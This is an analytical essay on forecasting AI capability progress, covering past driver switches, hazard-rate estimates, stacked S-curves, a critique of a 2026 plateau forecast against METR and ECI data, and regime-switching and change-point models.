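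AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best engine rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and occurred partly because the testers had moved some programs to faster computers.

In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which evaluated positions with a neural network, won a match against Stockfish, which evaluated them with hand-written rules. The hand-written approach kept improving, and by January 2020 Stockfish was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost.

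That August, Stockfish's developers replaced its evaluation with a small neural network of a type first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but kept the fast search. Most of the network's calculations carry over from one position to the next, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. In 60,000 test games, the engine with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the version users received a few weeks later was about 130 points stronger than the previous one.

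Progress then returned to about its old pace. Stockfish 6 and 7, from 2015 and 2016, had gained 50 and 60 points over their predecessors. Versions 16 through 19 gained up to 50, 46, 46 and 44. The comparison is rough because releases come at irregular intervals and very strong engines draw more games, which makes later points harder to gain. Still, these figures look like a one-time jump in strength.

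But the new driver kept contributing. According to the project's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points behind the network by August 2023, when the developers deleted it, compared with about 90 points three years earlier. The developers were now keeping up the usual pace of progress by improving the network. A forecaster in 2019 would have done well to extend the overall trend rather than expect neural networks to make progress permanently faster.

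### How long each takeover took

How long an idea takes to become dominant depends on what counts as its first result. For each idea, the table gives an early working version, the result that persuaded the field, and the date by which most leading developers had switched to it.

| Switch | Early version | Decisive result | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in vision | 2006 | 2012 | 2013–2014 |
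| Transformers | 2014 | 2017 | about 2019 |
| More text per parameter | – | 2022 | 2023 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Neural evaluation in chess | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |

The early version of the transformer was the attention mechanism, which translation researchers had added to recurrent networks. The early version of reasoning models was prompting a model to work step by step. The 2024 switch to reasoning models raised the ECI frontier's pace from between 6 and 11 points a year to about 14.

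In every case, the new method became dominant within two years of the result that persuaded the field. The stage before that result usually lasted longer, from two to six years. A method that becomes dominant by the end of 2028 has therefore probably already appeared in some form, even if its results so far look modest.

### From a count to a hazard rate

The simplest model assumes that switches arrive at random with a constant hazard rate *λ*, so the chance of a switch doesn't depend on the time since the last one. If *n* switches occurred in *T* years, the obvious estimate of *λ* is *n*/*T*, but with so few cases this estimate is very uncertain. A Bayesian forecaster represents that uncertainty with a prior distribution over *λ* and updates it on the evidence.

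The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with no strong opinion. For a rate like this one, it is proportional to 1/√*λ*, and it leads to the same conclusions whether the forecaster thinks in terms of switches per year or years per switch. After the update, the average rate is (*n* + ½)/*T*, and the chance of at least one switch in the next *h* years is

*P* = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *h*))^(*n* + ½)

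With four switches in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, the chance of another within two years is 1 − (14/16)^4.5, or about 45%. The average rate is 0.32 a year, close to the invented figure of 0.3 used earlier to weight a driver's limit against the longer trend. The 90% range for the rate is 0.12 to 0.60 a year, or from one switch every eight years to one every 20 months. The chance of no switch within five years is 55% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

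The result also depends on what counts.

| Switches counted since 2012 | Number | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a clear jump in scores (2012 and 2024) | 2 | 28% | 53% |
| The four cases without Chinchilla | 3 | 37% | 66% |
| The four cases | 4 | 45% | 75% |
| Adding the return to pretraining in 2026 | 5 | 52% | 81% |
| Also adding the large company-funded runs of 2015 and training on human feedback in 2022 | 7 | 63% | 90% |

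All of these counts are defensible. The return to pretraining counts as a driver switch if it made pretraining dominant again, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one company. Training on human feedback turned language models into useful assistants, although it did less for their scores on hard problems. Someone who already expects rapid change can easily find seven switches where a sceptic would find two, so forecasters should publish their list of cases along with the percentage.

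The starting date matters nearly as much. Beginning the count in 2012 guarantees at least one switch, because AlexNet is the reason for choosing that year. Beginning just after AlexNet leaves three switches and lowers the chance of a switch within two years to 37%. Beginning in 2000 spreads the same four switches over 26 years and lowers the chance to 28%.

The rate may not be constant either. The decisive results were 4.7, 4.8 and 2.5 years apart, so switches may be becoming more frequent as companies spend more on research. But three gaps are too few to establish a trend, and recent changes tend to seem more important than older ones of the same size. Deep networks and reasoning models are still prominent partly because later work hasn't yet made them seem routine, as it has with many techniques from the 2010s.

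### Methods that never took over

A list of successful switches leaves out the methods that people expected to take over but didn't. In 2017, for example, Geoffrey Hinton's group proposed capsule networks as a better way to recognise objects. The method attracted great interest but never displaced ordinary neural networks.

The 45% is the chance that some method will take over within two years, so these omissions don't bias it. They matter when someone applies the figure to a particular method. If ten candidates are equally plausible and at most one can take over, each has less than a 5% chance.

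Even widely adopted techniques rarely become drivers. Gundlach and colleagues tested several popular changes to the transformer and its training, including new activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation methods and optimisers. Most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. They attribute 88% of the total gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The sample overstates how much new ideas typically help, because it includes only techniques that other developers thought worth copying.

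The choice of field also introduces selection, since people study AI's driver switches because AI has progressed so quickly. In chess, one switch in the 42 years since 1984 gives a two-year chance of about 7%. AI's record deserves more weight because far more people and money now go into language models than ever went into chess engines. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 45% as typical of technology in general.

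The base rate also doesn't measure how much a new driver will add. Chinchilla saved compute without a visible jump in capability, and the full value of transformers emerged only after years of larger training runs. If the forecast depends on a new driver raising scores quickly enough to offset a stalled one, the relevant precedents are the two switches that produced a clear jump. On that basis, the chance of another within two years is closer to 28%.

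## Modelling progress as a stack of S-curves

A hazard rate gives the chance that a new driver will arrive, but a forecaster also needs to know how much it will add and how long the gains will last. One way to model this is to give each driver its own S-curve and add the curves together. The total can then keep rising steadily even though each curve eventually levels off.

### The logistic curve

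The most common S-curve is the logistic:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *t₀* is the midpoint (the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling), and *k* sets its steepness. Well before the midpoint, *y* grows by a nearly constant percentage, so it looks exponential. Absolute growth peaks at *kL*/4 a year at the midpoint, then slows as gradually as it built up. Climbing from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/*k* years.

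For example, OpenAI gained about 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If a driver adds 20 points in total and takes two years to go from 10% to 90% of that gain, *k* is about 2.2 and the driver adds 11 points a year at its fastest.

### How many curves steady growth needs

If a new S-curve worth 20 points begins every 1.5 years, the total rises by an average of 13.3 points a year. If the gap widens to 3 years, the average halves to 6.7. The steepness of the curves affects only how evenly the gains are spread over time.

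| New curve every | Average growth a year | Slowest | Fastest | Largest distance from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 13.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 0.2 points |
| 2 years | 10.0 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 0.6 points |
| 3 years | 6.7 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 1.9 points |

ECI scores are uncertain by two or three points, so all three totals would look like straight lines on a chart.

A straight line also gives little warning of a slowdown. If curves have been arriving every 1.5 years and then stop, the total is still growing by 12.6 points a year at the midpoint of the last curve. Growth falls to about 4 points a year one year after that midpoint, and to about half a point a year two years after it.

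The main driver switched four times between 2012 and 2026, or once every 3.5 years. At 20 points each, the switches would add 5.7 points a year, but the ECI frontier has gained about 14 a year in the reasoning era. Either each driver is worth nearly 50 points, or smaller improvements supply much of the growth. The second is more likely, since developers also keep improving training text, tools and reinforcement learning problems without changing their main driver. Some of the growth may also be linear rather than S-shaped. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the score rises in a straight line for as long as the growth in compute is funded.

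### Foster, Christensen and Kurzweil

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow while researchers learn the basics, speeds up once they have, and slows again near a physical limit. Companies that keep refining the old technology then lose to those working on its successor.

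Most AI charts plot progress against time instead of effort, so a flat stretch can mean either that a technology has reached its limit or that people have stopped working on it. A shift of effort away from pretraining probably explains part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, tested Foster's idea on disk drives in 1992. Some manufacturers abandoned an older type of recording head because they thought it was near its limit, while others kept improving it well past that point. The apparent plateau depended on the company as well as on physics. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen added that a successor technology may look worse on the usual measure at first. For example, smaller disk drives held less data, but makers of small computers wanted them.

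Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to the whole history of computing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Computers had moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that pressure to find a replacement grew as each technology neared its limit, so the series of S-curves produced exponential growth. This assumes that a new curve always follows. His evidence is also a list of successes, with the boundaries between technologies drawn in hindsight. When clock speeds stalled, the same pressure produced only a partial replacement.

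### Whether technologies follow S-curves

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the pattern in 2005 with data on 14 technologies from four markets, including printers and computer monitors. They found that a single S-curve described the record poorly, because a typical technology improved in sharp jumps separated by long periods with no improvement. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, whereas in the standard account a new technology starts below the old one and overtakes it once.

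In 2012, Sood, Tellis and two colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets and found that a model made of steps and waits predicted performance better than the usual growth curves.

This finding doesn't change the supply calculation, because a 20-point step every 1.5 years also averages 13.3 points a year. It does change how a forecaster should interpret a pause. On a logistic curve, a slowdown after rapid growth means that the ceiling is near. If progress comes in steps, a pause is little evidence of how much progress remains, and a company that mistakes it for a ceiling may give up too early. OpenAI's loss record, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, looks more like a step than an S-curve. However, some of the pattern comes from how people measure progress, since a record of the best product on sale can only rise when someone releases a new one.

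### One curve for base models and one for reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied S-curves to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They argued that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

Their data came from METR's original study of 170 tasks. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A single logistic curve fitted to these models' time horizons had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over. METR had tried a similar curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

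They then separated the base model from its reasoning ability:

*h* = *γ₁* · *b*(*d*) · (1 + *γ₂* · *r*(*d*))

Here *h* is the time horizon and *d* is the model's release date. The base capability *b* and the reasoning quality *r* each follow a logistic curve, and *r* is zero for models that do not reason. The constants *γ₁* and *γ₂* set how much each part contributes. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. This is still a stack of curves, because multiplying time horizons adds their logarithms, and ECI points roughly track the logarithm of the time horizon.

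The midpoint for base models was 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. The midpoint for reasoning was 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Only another breakthrough as large as reasoning would sustain exponential growth.

Ge and colleagues also proved that when *n* logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied, the product's growth rate starts at *n*, in suitable units, and falls by about one each time a curve flattens. With three curves, the rate goes from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Growth in this simplified model therefore slows from the first midpoint onwards, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning models appear.

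### What the goodness of fit establishes

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the time horizons, in minutes squared.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

These figures, which seem to favour the S-curves, depend almost entirely on the latest models because the errors are measured in minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 20% adds 50 to the average, while predicting double GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes adds only 1.

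The single logistic shows what can go wrong. Its ceiling is about three and a half hours, given a midpoint in June 2025, a time horizon of 137 minutes at GPT-5's release and the doubling time of 135 days seen that year. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling in November 2025, and METR published the result before the preprint appeared. Extending the same curve backwards gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about three seconds.

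The last row of the table is also odd. If the reasoning term is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The errors in the table therefore depend on the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

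Whether a curve even has a midpoint depends on the scale. On a logarithmic axis, a single logistic curve measured in minutes has no midpoint and slows from the start. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same objection to any claim that progress is exponential or has hit a wall.

### The plateau forecast after mid-2026

The two-part model is a better test because its plateau was still in the future. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is 6 June 2026, so reasoning could at most double the time horizon after that date. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months gives about 6 hours on that date. The plateau should therefore have been at roughly 12 hours, or a little higher if base models could still add to the horizon.

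METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on 20 February, eleven days after the preprint. In November, Faisal reported a task length of about a working week. Taken as 40 hours, that is more than three times the plateau.

These readings have large errors. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The errors could be large enough that the forecast was still right, but the ECI also kept rising.

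Anyone who tested the forecast against the ECI in August would have mistaken a gap between releases for a plateau. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, three days after the predicted midpoint for reasoning, and no model had beaten it by the end of August. On 27 August the record was 2.5 points below Epoch AI's trend line. Lee then reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 166, about level with the trend line in late September. A recalculation of the index accounts for perhaps one point of that rise.

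Evidence from inside Anthropic also counts against a plateau. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its assessment, METR found no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Poor results outside the benchmarks do not by themselves show that progress has reached a plateau. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. But a single test measures how good the models are and cannot show whether they have stopped improving. Naam's evidence that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend is more relevant, but it still shows growth.

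METR's original trend was too low as well. Extended from GPT-5, it gives about 10.5 hours by late November.

The most likely reason the plateau did not appear is that base models started improving quickly again in 2026, and a logistic curve can only rise once. The data also contained little evidence that base models were near a ceiling. The last model in the set that clearly did not use reasoning came out on 22 October 2024, a month before the estimated midpoint. After that, the base model's contribution could only be estimated from the performance of reasoning models.

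Ge and colleagues did say that a breakthrough could prevent the plateau, and faster pretraining was arguably such a breakthrough. But almost any continued growth can be explained that way afterwards. Forecasters who include this exception need to define a breakthrough in advance, for example as a new technique that adds at least ten ECI points within a year.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

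A deeper problem is that a logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from data collected before its midpoint. The three curves below have ceilings of 20, 40 and 80 points, with steepness and midpoints chosen so that they agree closely for the first two years.

| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 40 | Ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
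| 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 36.0 | 60.2 |

Year 2 is the midpoint of the lowest curve. Up to then, the curves never differ by more than 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single ECI score. One curve would still fit the data best, but random errors in a few scores would determine which. Two years later, the highest and lowest curves are about 40 points apart, or eight doublings of the time horizon.

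METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, which is that small changes early on can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues had data on seven reasoning models, and the last came out more than six months before their estimated midpoint, so their June 2026 date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

In the table, the curves become distinguishable between six months and a year after the lowest midpoint. In a stack, even waiting that long may not be enough, because the next driver can start adding points just as the old one flattens. The total then shows no bend and doesn't reveal the ceiling of each part. Researchers therefore have to measure the parts separately, for example by tracking pretraining loss, or by fitting a saturating curve to reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model, as Khatri and colleagues did.

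### Where the model still helps

A logistic curve works much better when something other than the fit sets the ceiling. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and reinforcement learning cannot use more than all of a developer's training compute. With *L* known, the formula rearranges to

ln(*y* / (*L* − *y*)) = *k*(*t* − *t₀*)

which is a straight line in time. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 30% in a year, the left side goes from −2.20 to −0.85. Adding the same amount again gives 62% after the second year and 86% after the third, whereas a straight line through the scores themselves gives 50% and 70%. The forecaster should lower the ceiling if some of the questions have wrong answers.

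The stack is more useful for comparing scenarios for overall capability than for predicting when it will plateau. For example, a three-year forecast could start at the midpoint of the latest of the 20-point curves that arrive every 1.5 years. The total then gains 11 points if no new curve follows, 29 if one more arrives on schedule, and 40 if curves keep arriving on schedule.

Choosing between those figures requires evidence from outside the fitted curve, such as which techniques already work on a small scale and how much developers are spending on them. A forecaster who uses the stack should list the expected successors, with a start date, size and probability for each. Others can then challenge each entry separately, which is harder with a single growth rate.

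## Regime-switching models and forecasts that survive a break

Forecasting with a stack of S-curves requires a start date, size and probability for every future driver. Regime-switching models describe only the trend's slope, which stays the same for a while and then changes. Economists developed these models for economies that alternate between growth and recession.

### Hamilton's hidden regimes

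In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) applied a regime-switching model to US national output after the Second World War. In the model, the economy is always in one of two regimes, each with its own average growth rate, but the regime can't be observed directly. The estimated regimes corresponded to expansions and recessions, and Hamilton estimated that a typical recession left output permanently 3% lower.

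Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, explains that a complete model needs the probability of a change as well as the averages before and after a break, because nobody could have known the date of the break in advance. The simplest assumption is a Markov chain, in which the chance of switching depends only on the current regime.

To apply this to the ECI, we can use Epoch AI's slopes of 6 points a year for conventional models and 14 for reasoning models. In half a year, the frontier gains 3 points on average in the slow regime and 7 in the fast one. Suppose gains vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the switching probabilities are as follows.

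| | Slow next half-year | Fast next half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow now | 90% | 10% |
| Fast now | 10% | 90% |

The 90% is invented. The base rate of driver switches would imply about 85%, but some switches leave the slope unchanged.

Now suppose that a forecaster is 80% confident that the fast regime holds at the end of 2026, and the frontier gains only 4 points in the next six months. The forecaster updates that belief in three steps:

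1. Allow for a switch. The chance of being in the fast regime during the new half-year is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.
2. Work out how well each regime explains the new gain. For a bell curve, the relative likelihood is e^(−(gain − average)²/(2 × 3²)), which is 0.95 for the slow regime and 0.61 for the fast one.
3. Multiply each regime's probability by its likelihood, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

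| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the end of 2026 | 20% | 80% |
| After allowing for a switch | 26% | 74% |
| Likelihood of a 4-point gain | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Updated belief | 35% | 65% |

The expected gain over the following half-year is now 5.5 points, down from 6.0 before the new score arrived. The change is small because the 4-point gain is close to the midpoint between the two regimes' averages, and a gain at that midpoint, 5 points, would favour neither regime. After two more half-years with 4-point gains, the probability of the fast regime would fall to 51% and then 40%, so it would take 18 months of such gains to make the slow regime more likely than the fast one. By contrast, a single half-year with no gain would cut the probability of the fast regime to 24%.

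The result doesn't depend much on the exact slopes. When Epoch AI split the record by date, it found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. With those slopes, the fast regime has a probability of 59% after the same 4-point gain. A more serious problem is that errors in successive gains are correlated, because overrating a model makes one gain look too large and the next too small.

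In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the two averages, the amount of noise and the switching probabilities. A computer tries many combinations of values, runs the update through the whole record for each combination, and keeps the one that makes the observed scores most probable.

### How long a regime lasts

If a regime continues from one period to the next with probability *p*, it lasts 1/(1 − *p*) periods on average. Let *D* be the expected length of a regime that has just begun. The regime lasts at least one period, and with probability *p* it continues. Since the chance of a switch never changes, the expected remaining length is then *D* again:

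*D* = 1 + *pD*, so *D* = 1/(1 − *p*)

At 90% persistence, a regime lasts ten half-years on average, or five years. At 85% the average is 3.3 years and at 95% it is ten years, so a small error in *p* makes a large difference to a long forecast.

Individual regimes vary widely around that average. The chance that one lasts exactly *d* periods is *p*^(*d*−1)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *d* is 1. In *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, Koop and Potter (2004) point out that this distribution may be too restrictive for some applications. It seems wrong for AI, because a driver that has just begun to scale is less likely to run out in its first six months than after several years of growth. In *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, Koop and Potter (2004) instead give regime lengths a Poisson distribution, under which the most likely length can be more than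 one period.

### Regimes that do not come back

Hamilton's model suits an economy because growth usually resumes after a recession. Applied to the ECI, the two-regime version can forecast average slopes only between 6 and 14 points a year. With the switching table above, each regime holds half the time in the long run, so distant forecasts always approach 10 points a year.

A change-point model lets each new regime have its own slope. In Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, the process either stays in its current regime or moves to the next, and never returns to an old one.

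To forecast a slope that nobody has seen yet, *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) treats the slopes of all regimes as draws from one distribution, which it estimates from past regimes. If those regimes were similar, the next one will probably resemble them, and if they varied a lot, the forecast range widens. Hamilton's model is the special case in which the slope can take only a few values. Assuming that regimes recur makes estimation more efficient if they do, but leaves the estimates wrong, even with unlimited data, if they don't.

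AI fits the change-point model better. Even when developers returned to an old driver, pretraining, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as it had before. A new driver could also add to the existing ones and push the ECI's slope well above 14. If reinforcement learning stalled, progress might return to roughly its old rate, but a distribution centred on past slopes also allows for that.

Pesaran and colleagues tested their method on the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast each of the next 60 months while allowing for new breaks. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and forecasts that ruled out a new break stayed too high. All 60 forecasts started from the same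 month, so this is only one episode, but it shows how much less accurate a forecast can be when it assumes that the latest regime will last.

### Why forecasts fail after a break

Economic forecasting theory used to assume that the process behind the data stayed the same. Clements and Hendry (1996) argued that this assumption left out the cause of some of the most dramatic forecasting failures. They later identified shifts in a series' average as the main cause.

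If the average yearly gain moves from 6 points to 14, a model that still uses 6 will forecast gains that are on average 8 points too low each year until someone changes it. Other faults do less damage. For example, omitting a relevant variable whose average stays the same makes a model's errors larger, but they still fall on both sides of zero. A poor model can therefore forecast adequately until a break, after which even a model that had been exactly right can fail badly.

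A quick remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to all later forecasts. Another is differencing, which in its simplest form starts from the latest value and extends the latest rate of change. Both adjust forecasts to a shift without requiring the forecaster to know its cause. But they also carry the noise in the latest observations into the forecast, so they reduce bias but increase variance.

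For example, the ECI trend up to June 2024 rose by 2.3 points a year and missed o1's score by 12.9 points. The table shows what each method would have predicted on the day of o1's release.

| Method | o3, April 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 130.6 | 133.2 |
| Intercept correction: old slope, starting from o1 | 143.4 | 146.1 |
| Differencing: slope from o1-mini to o1, starting from o1 | 150.2 | 176.5 |
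| Average of the two corrected forecasts | 146.8 | 161.3 |
| Actual score | 147.1 | 162.5 |

Intercept correction removed most of the error for the first four months. After 18 months its forecast was 16 points too low, because it had corrected the level but kept the old slope. Differencing was 14 points too high because it extended a slope of 23 points a year, estimated from just two models released three months apart. The average of the two forecasts did very well, partly by luck, because their errors were similar in size and opposite in direction.

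Correcting a forecast for a surprise can also be a mistake. A single high score may come from a lasting jump or from a test that overrated the model, and in the second case the correction adds the measurement error to every later forecast. In British forecasts after 2007, corrections kept models of economic output from repeatedly missing the recession in the same direction, but they didn't improve forecasts of unemployment, whose average hadn't shifted much.

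None of these corrections can help with a break that happens after the forecast. To account for such a break, a forecaster needs a probability of future breaks, which change-point models supply.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often better to keep some data from before a break than to discard it all. Old data pull the estimate towards the old regime, but they also average out noise. It is better to keep more of them when the break was small, when the data have become noisier since, or when few observations have arrived since the break.

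In the simplest case, the forecaster is estimating an average and the noise is the same before and after the break. The best share of the window to take from before the break is then

share = 1 / (2*nδ*²)

where *n* is the number of observations since the break and *δ* is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the answer is one or more, the forecaster should use all the old data.

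By September 2026, four half-years had passed since the first reasoning models. If the earlier pace was 6 points a year, the half-yearly gain rose by 4 points and *δ* is 1.33. The formula then gives the old data a share of 7%, which is less than one half-year, so the forecaster should drop it. But without GPT-4, the earlier pace looks more like 11 points a year, which makes *δ* 0.5 and the share 50%. That would mean keeping four old half-years, but only three are available since GPT-4.

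The next table shows the typical error in the estimated current pace, in points a year, again assuming independent noise of 3 points in each half-year's gain.

| Data used | If the earlier pace was 6 | If the earlier pace was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Two years since the break | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All three and a half years since GPT-4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Keeping data from before the break lowers the error by 0.4 points if the break was small and raises it by 1.1 points if it was large. Which case applies depends largely on one old model, so starting the window at the break is safer. Using only the latest year would make sense if the slope had changed again, for example because of the faster pretraining gains in 2026. Progress within the reasoning era has been even, which suggests that the true noise is below 3 points and also favours dropping the old data.

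Windows can be too short to use. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations for each estimated parameter, so a straight line, which has two parameters, needs four to six. Since o1-mini, a new model has set an ECI record about every 53 days. At that rate, a forecaster would have to wait five to nine months after a break before fitting a line to the new regime alone.

The formula also requires the size and date of the break, which are hard to estimate. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, methods for calculating the best share usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data. The alternative is pooling, in which the forecaster fits the same model to windows with many starting dates and averages the forecasts.

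Pooling did better than dropping the old data when the break was small. With a small break three-quarters of the way through 100 observations, pooling cut the mean squared error by 21% compared with using all the data, while estimating the break's date and dropping everything before it cut the error by 14%. When the break was twice as large, its date was easier to find, and dropping the old data cut the error by 60%, compared with 44% for pooling. For the ECI, pooling the slope of 14 points a year from the reasoning era with the slope of 11 since GPT-4 gives 12.5 points a year.

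When a series has several breaks, the best estimation window depends on their pattern. If each regime is faster than the one before, early data become steadily less useful. If slopes tend to return to a long-run average, early data may describe the next regime better than recent data. A forecaster who thinks the reasoning era was a one-time catch-up should therefore use a longer window than one who thinks AI assistance is speeding up research.

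### What about twenty models cannot settle

Tests for past breaks can show that the slope changed, but not how long the new slope will last. Hamilton warns that switching probabilities are hard to estimate when a record contains few switches. The ECI frontier contains one fairly clear switch to a faster regime and none back. The best-fitting probability of staying in the fast regime is therefore 100%, so a model fitted without a prior would predict that the fast regime never ends.

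The slope of the next regime is even less certain. If we treat the slopes of 6 and 14 points a year as two draws from a normal distribution with unknown average and spread, the 95% range for a third draw is −78 to 98 points a year. The frontier can't fall, so the slope can't be negative. Any useful range has to come mostly from the forecaster's prior beliefs about slopes.

The chance of another break depends on the prior in the same way. There are six transitions between the seven half-years since GPT-4, and the slope changed at one of them. A Beta prior, a standard choice for an unknown probability, acts like extra transitions the forecaster has already observed. All three forecasters in the table below use this same record.

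| Prior for persistence | Equivalent extra steps | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 1 without a change, 1 with | 62% |
| Centred on 90% | 18 without, 2 with | 37% |
| Chib's prior for coal-mining data | 8 without, 0.1 with | 25% |

A longer record doesn't necessarily remove this dependence on the prior. Koop and Potter reanalysed 112 years of coal-mining disasters, a record with one or two breaks. They put the probability of two or more disasters in the following year at over a third with Chib's prior and about a fifth with their own priors, which treated possible break dates more evenly.

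Part of the difference came from requiring a fixed number of breaks within the record. Chib's model had to put 76% of the prior probability on the last possible year to guarantee that one break occurred. When Koop and Potter required two breaks, their estimates of the second break's date clustered at the end of the data. For the same reason, a forecaster who insists on a second break in the ECI could easily find a spurious one in the latest few models. Koop and Potter solve this by letting breaks fall after the record ends, so the data can also show that the second break hasn't happened yet.

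Change-point models are built on the assumption that future regimes will resemble past ones in length and slope, just as the S-curves of Ge and colleagues had a plateau built in. Forecasters who use these models should therefore publish their priors and show how the forecast changes under other reasonable ones.

More data of the same kind will arrive slowly, since even seven records a year may include no new break. Hamilton's update works for several series at once, so a forecaster could combine the ECI with pretraining loss and separate scores for each company to help identify the current regime. But companies that adopt the same driver at different dates don't provide independent evidence about how often new drivers appear, so the estimated chance of another break would still depend largely on the prior.

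## Judging candidates for the next driver

A forecaster can use change-point models and base rates without knowing what the next driver of AI progress will be. But studying current techniques can improve the forecast, because the next driver has probably already produced results somewhere. At the end of 2026, the main candidates are learning from deployment, reinforcement learning on work that no program can grade, large teams of agents, new pretraining data and methods, and AI systems that do AI research.

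### Five tests for a candidate

Researchers publish impressive demonstrations all the time, and few of them lead to a new driver. Five questions help to pick out the ones that might:

- Input: can developers keep multiplying something, such as compute, problems or hours of experience, by spending more?
- Returns: has anyone measured capability at several levels of that input?
- Room: how many tenfold increases remain before the input reaches a limit?
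- Bottleneck: what will stop it, and does the same thing limit other drivers?
- Time: how long will it take to get from a first convincing result to wide use?

The answers on returns and room combine into a rough estimate of size:

points still available = points per tenfold increase × tenfold increases remaining

For reinforcement learning at o1's release, multiplying the earlier figures of 6.5 points per tenfold increase and 2.2 tenfold increases gives about 14 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

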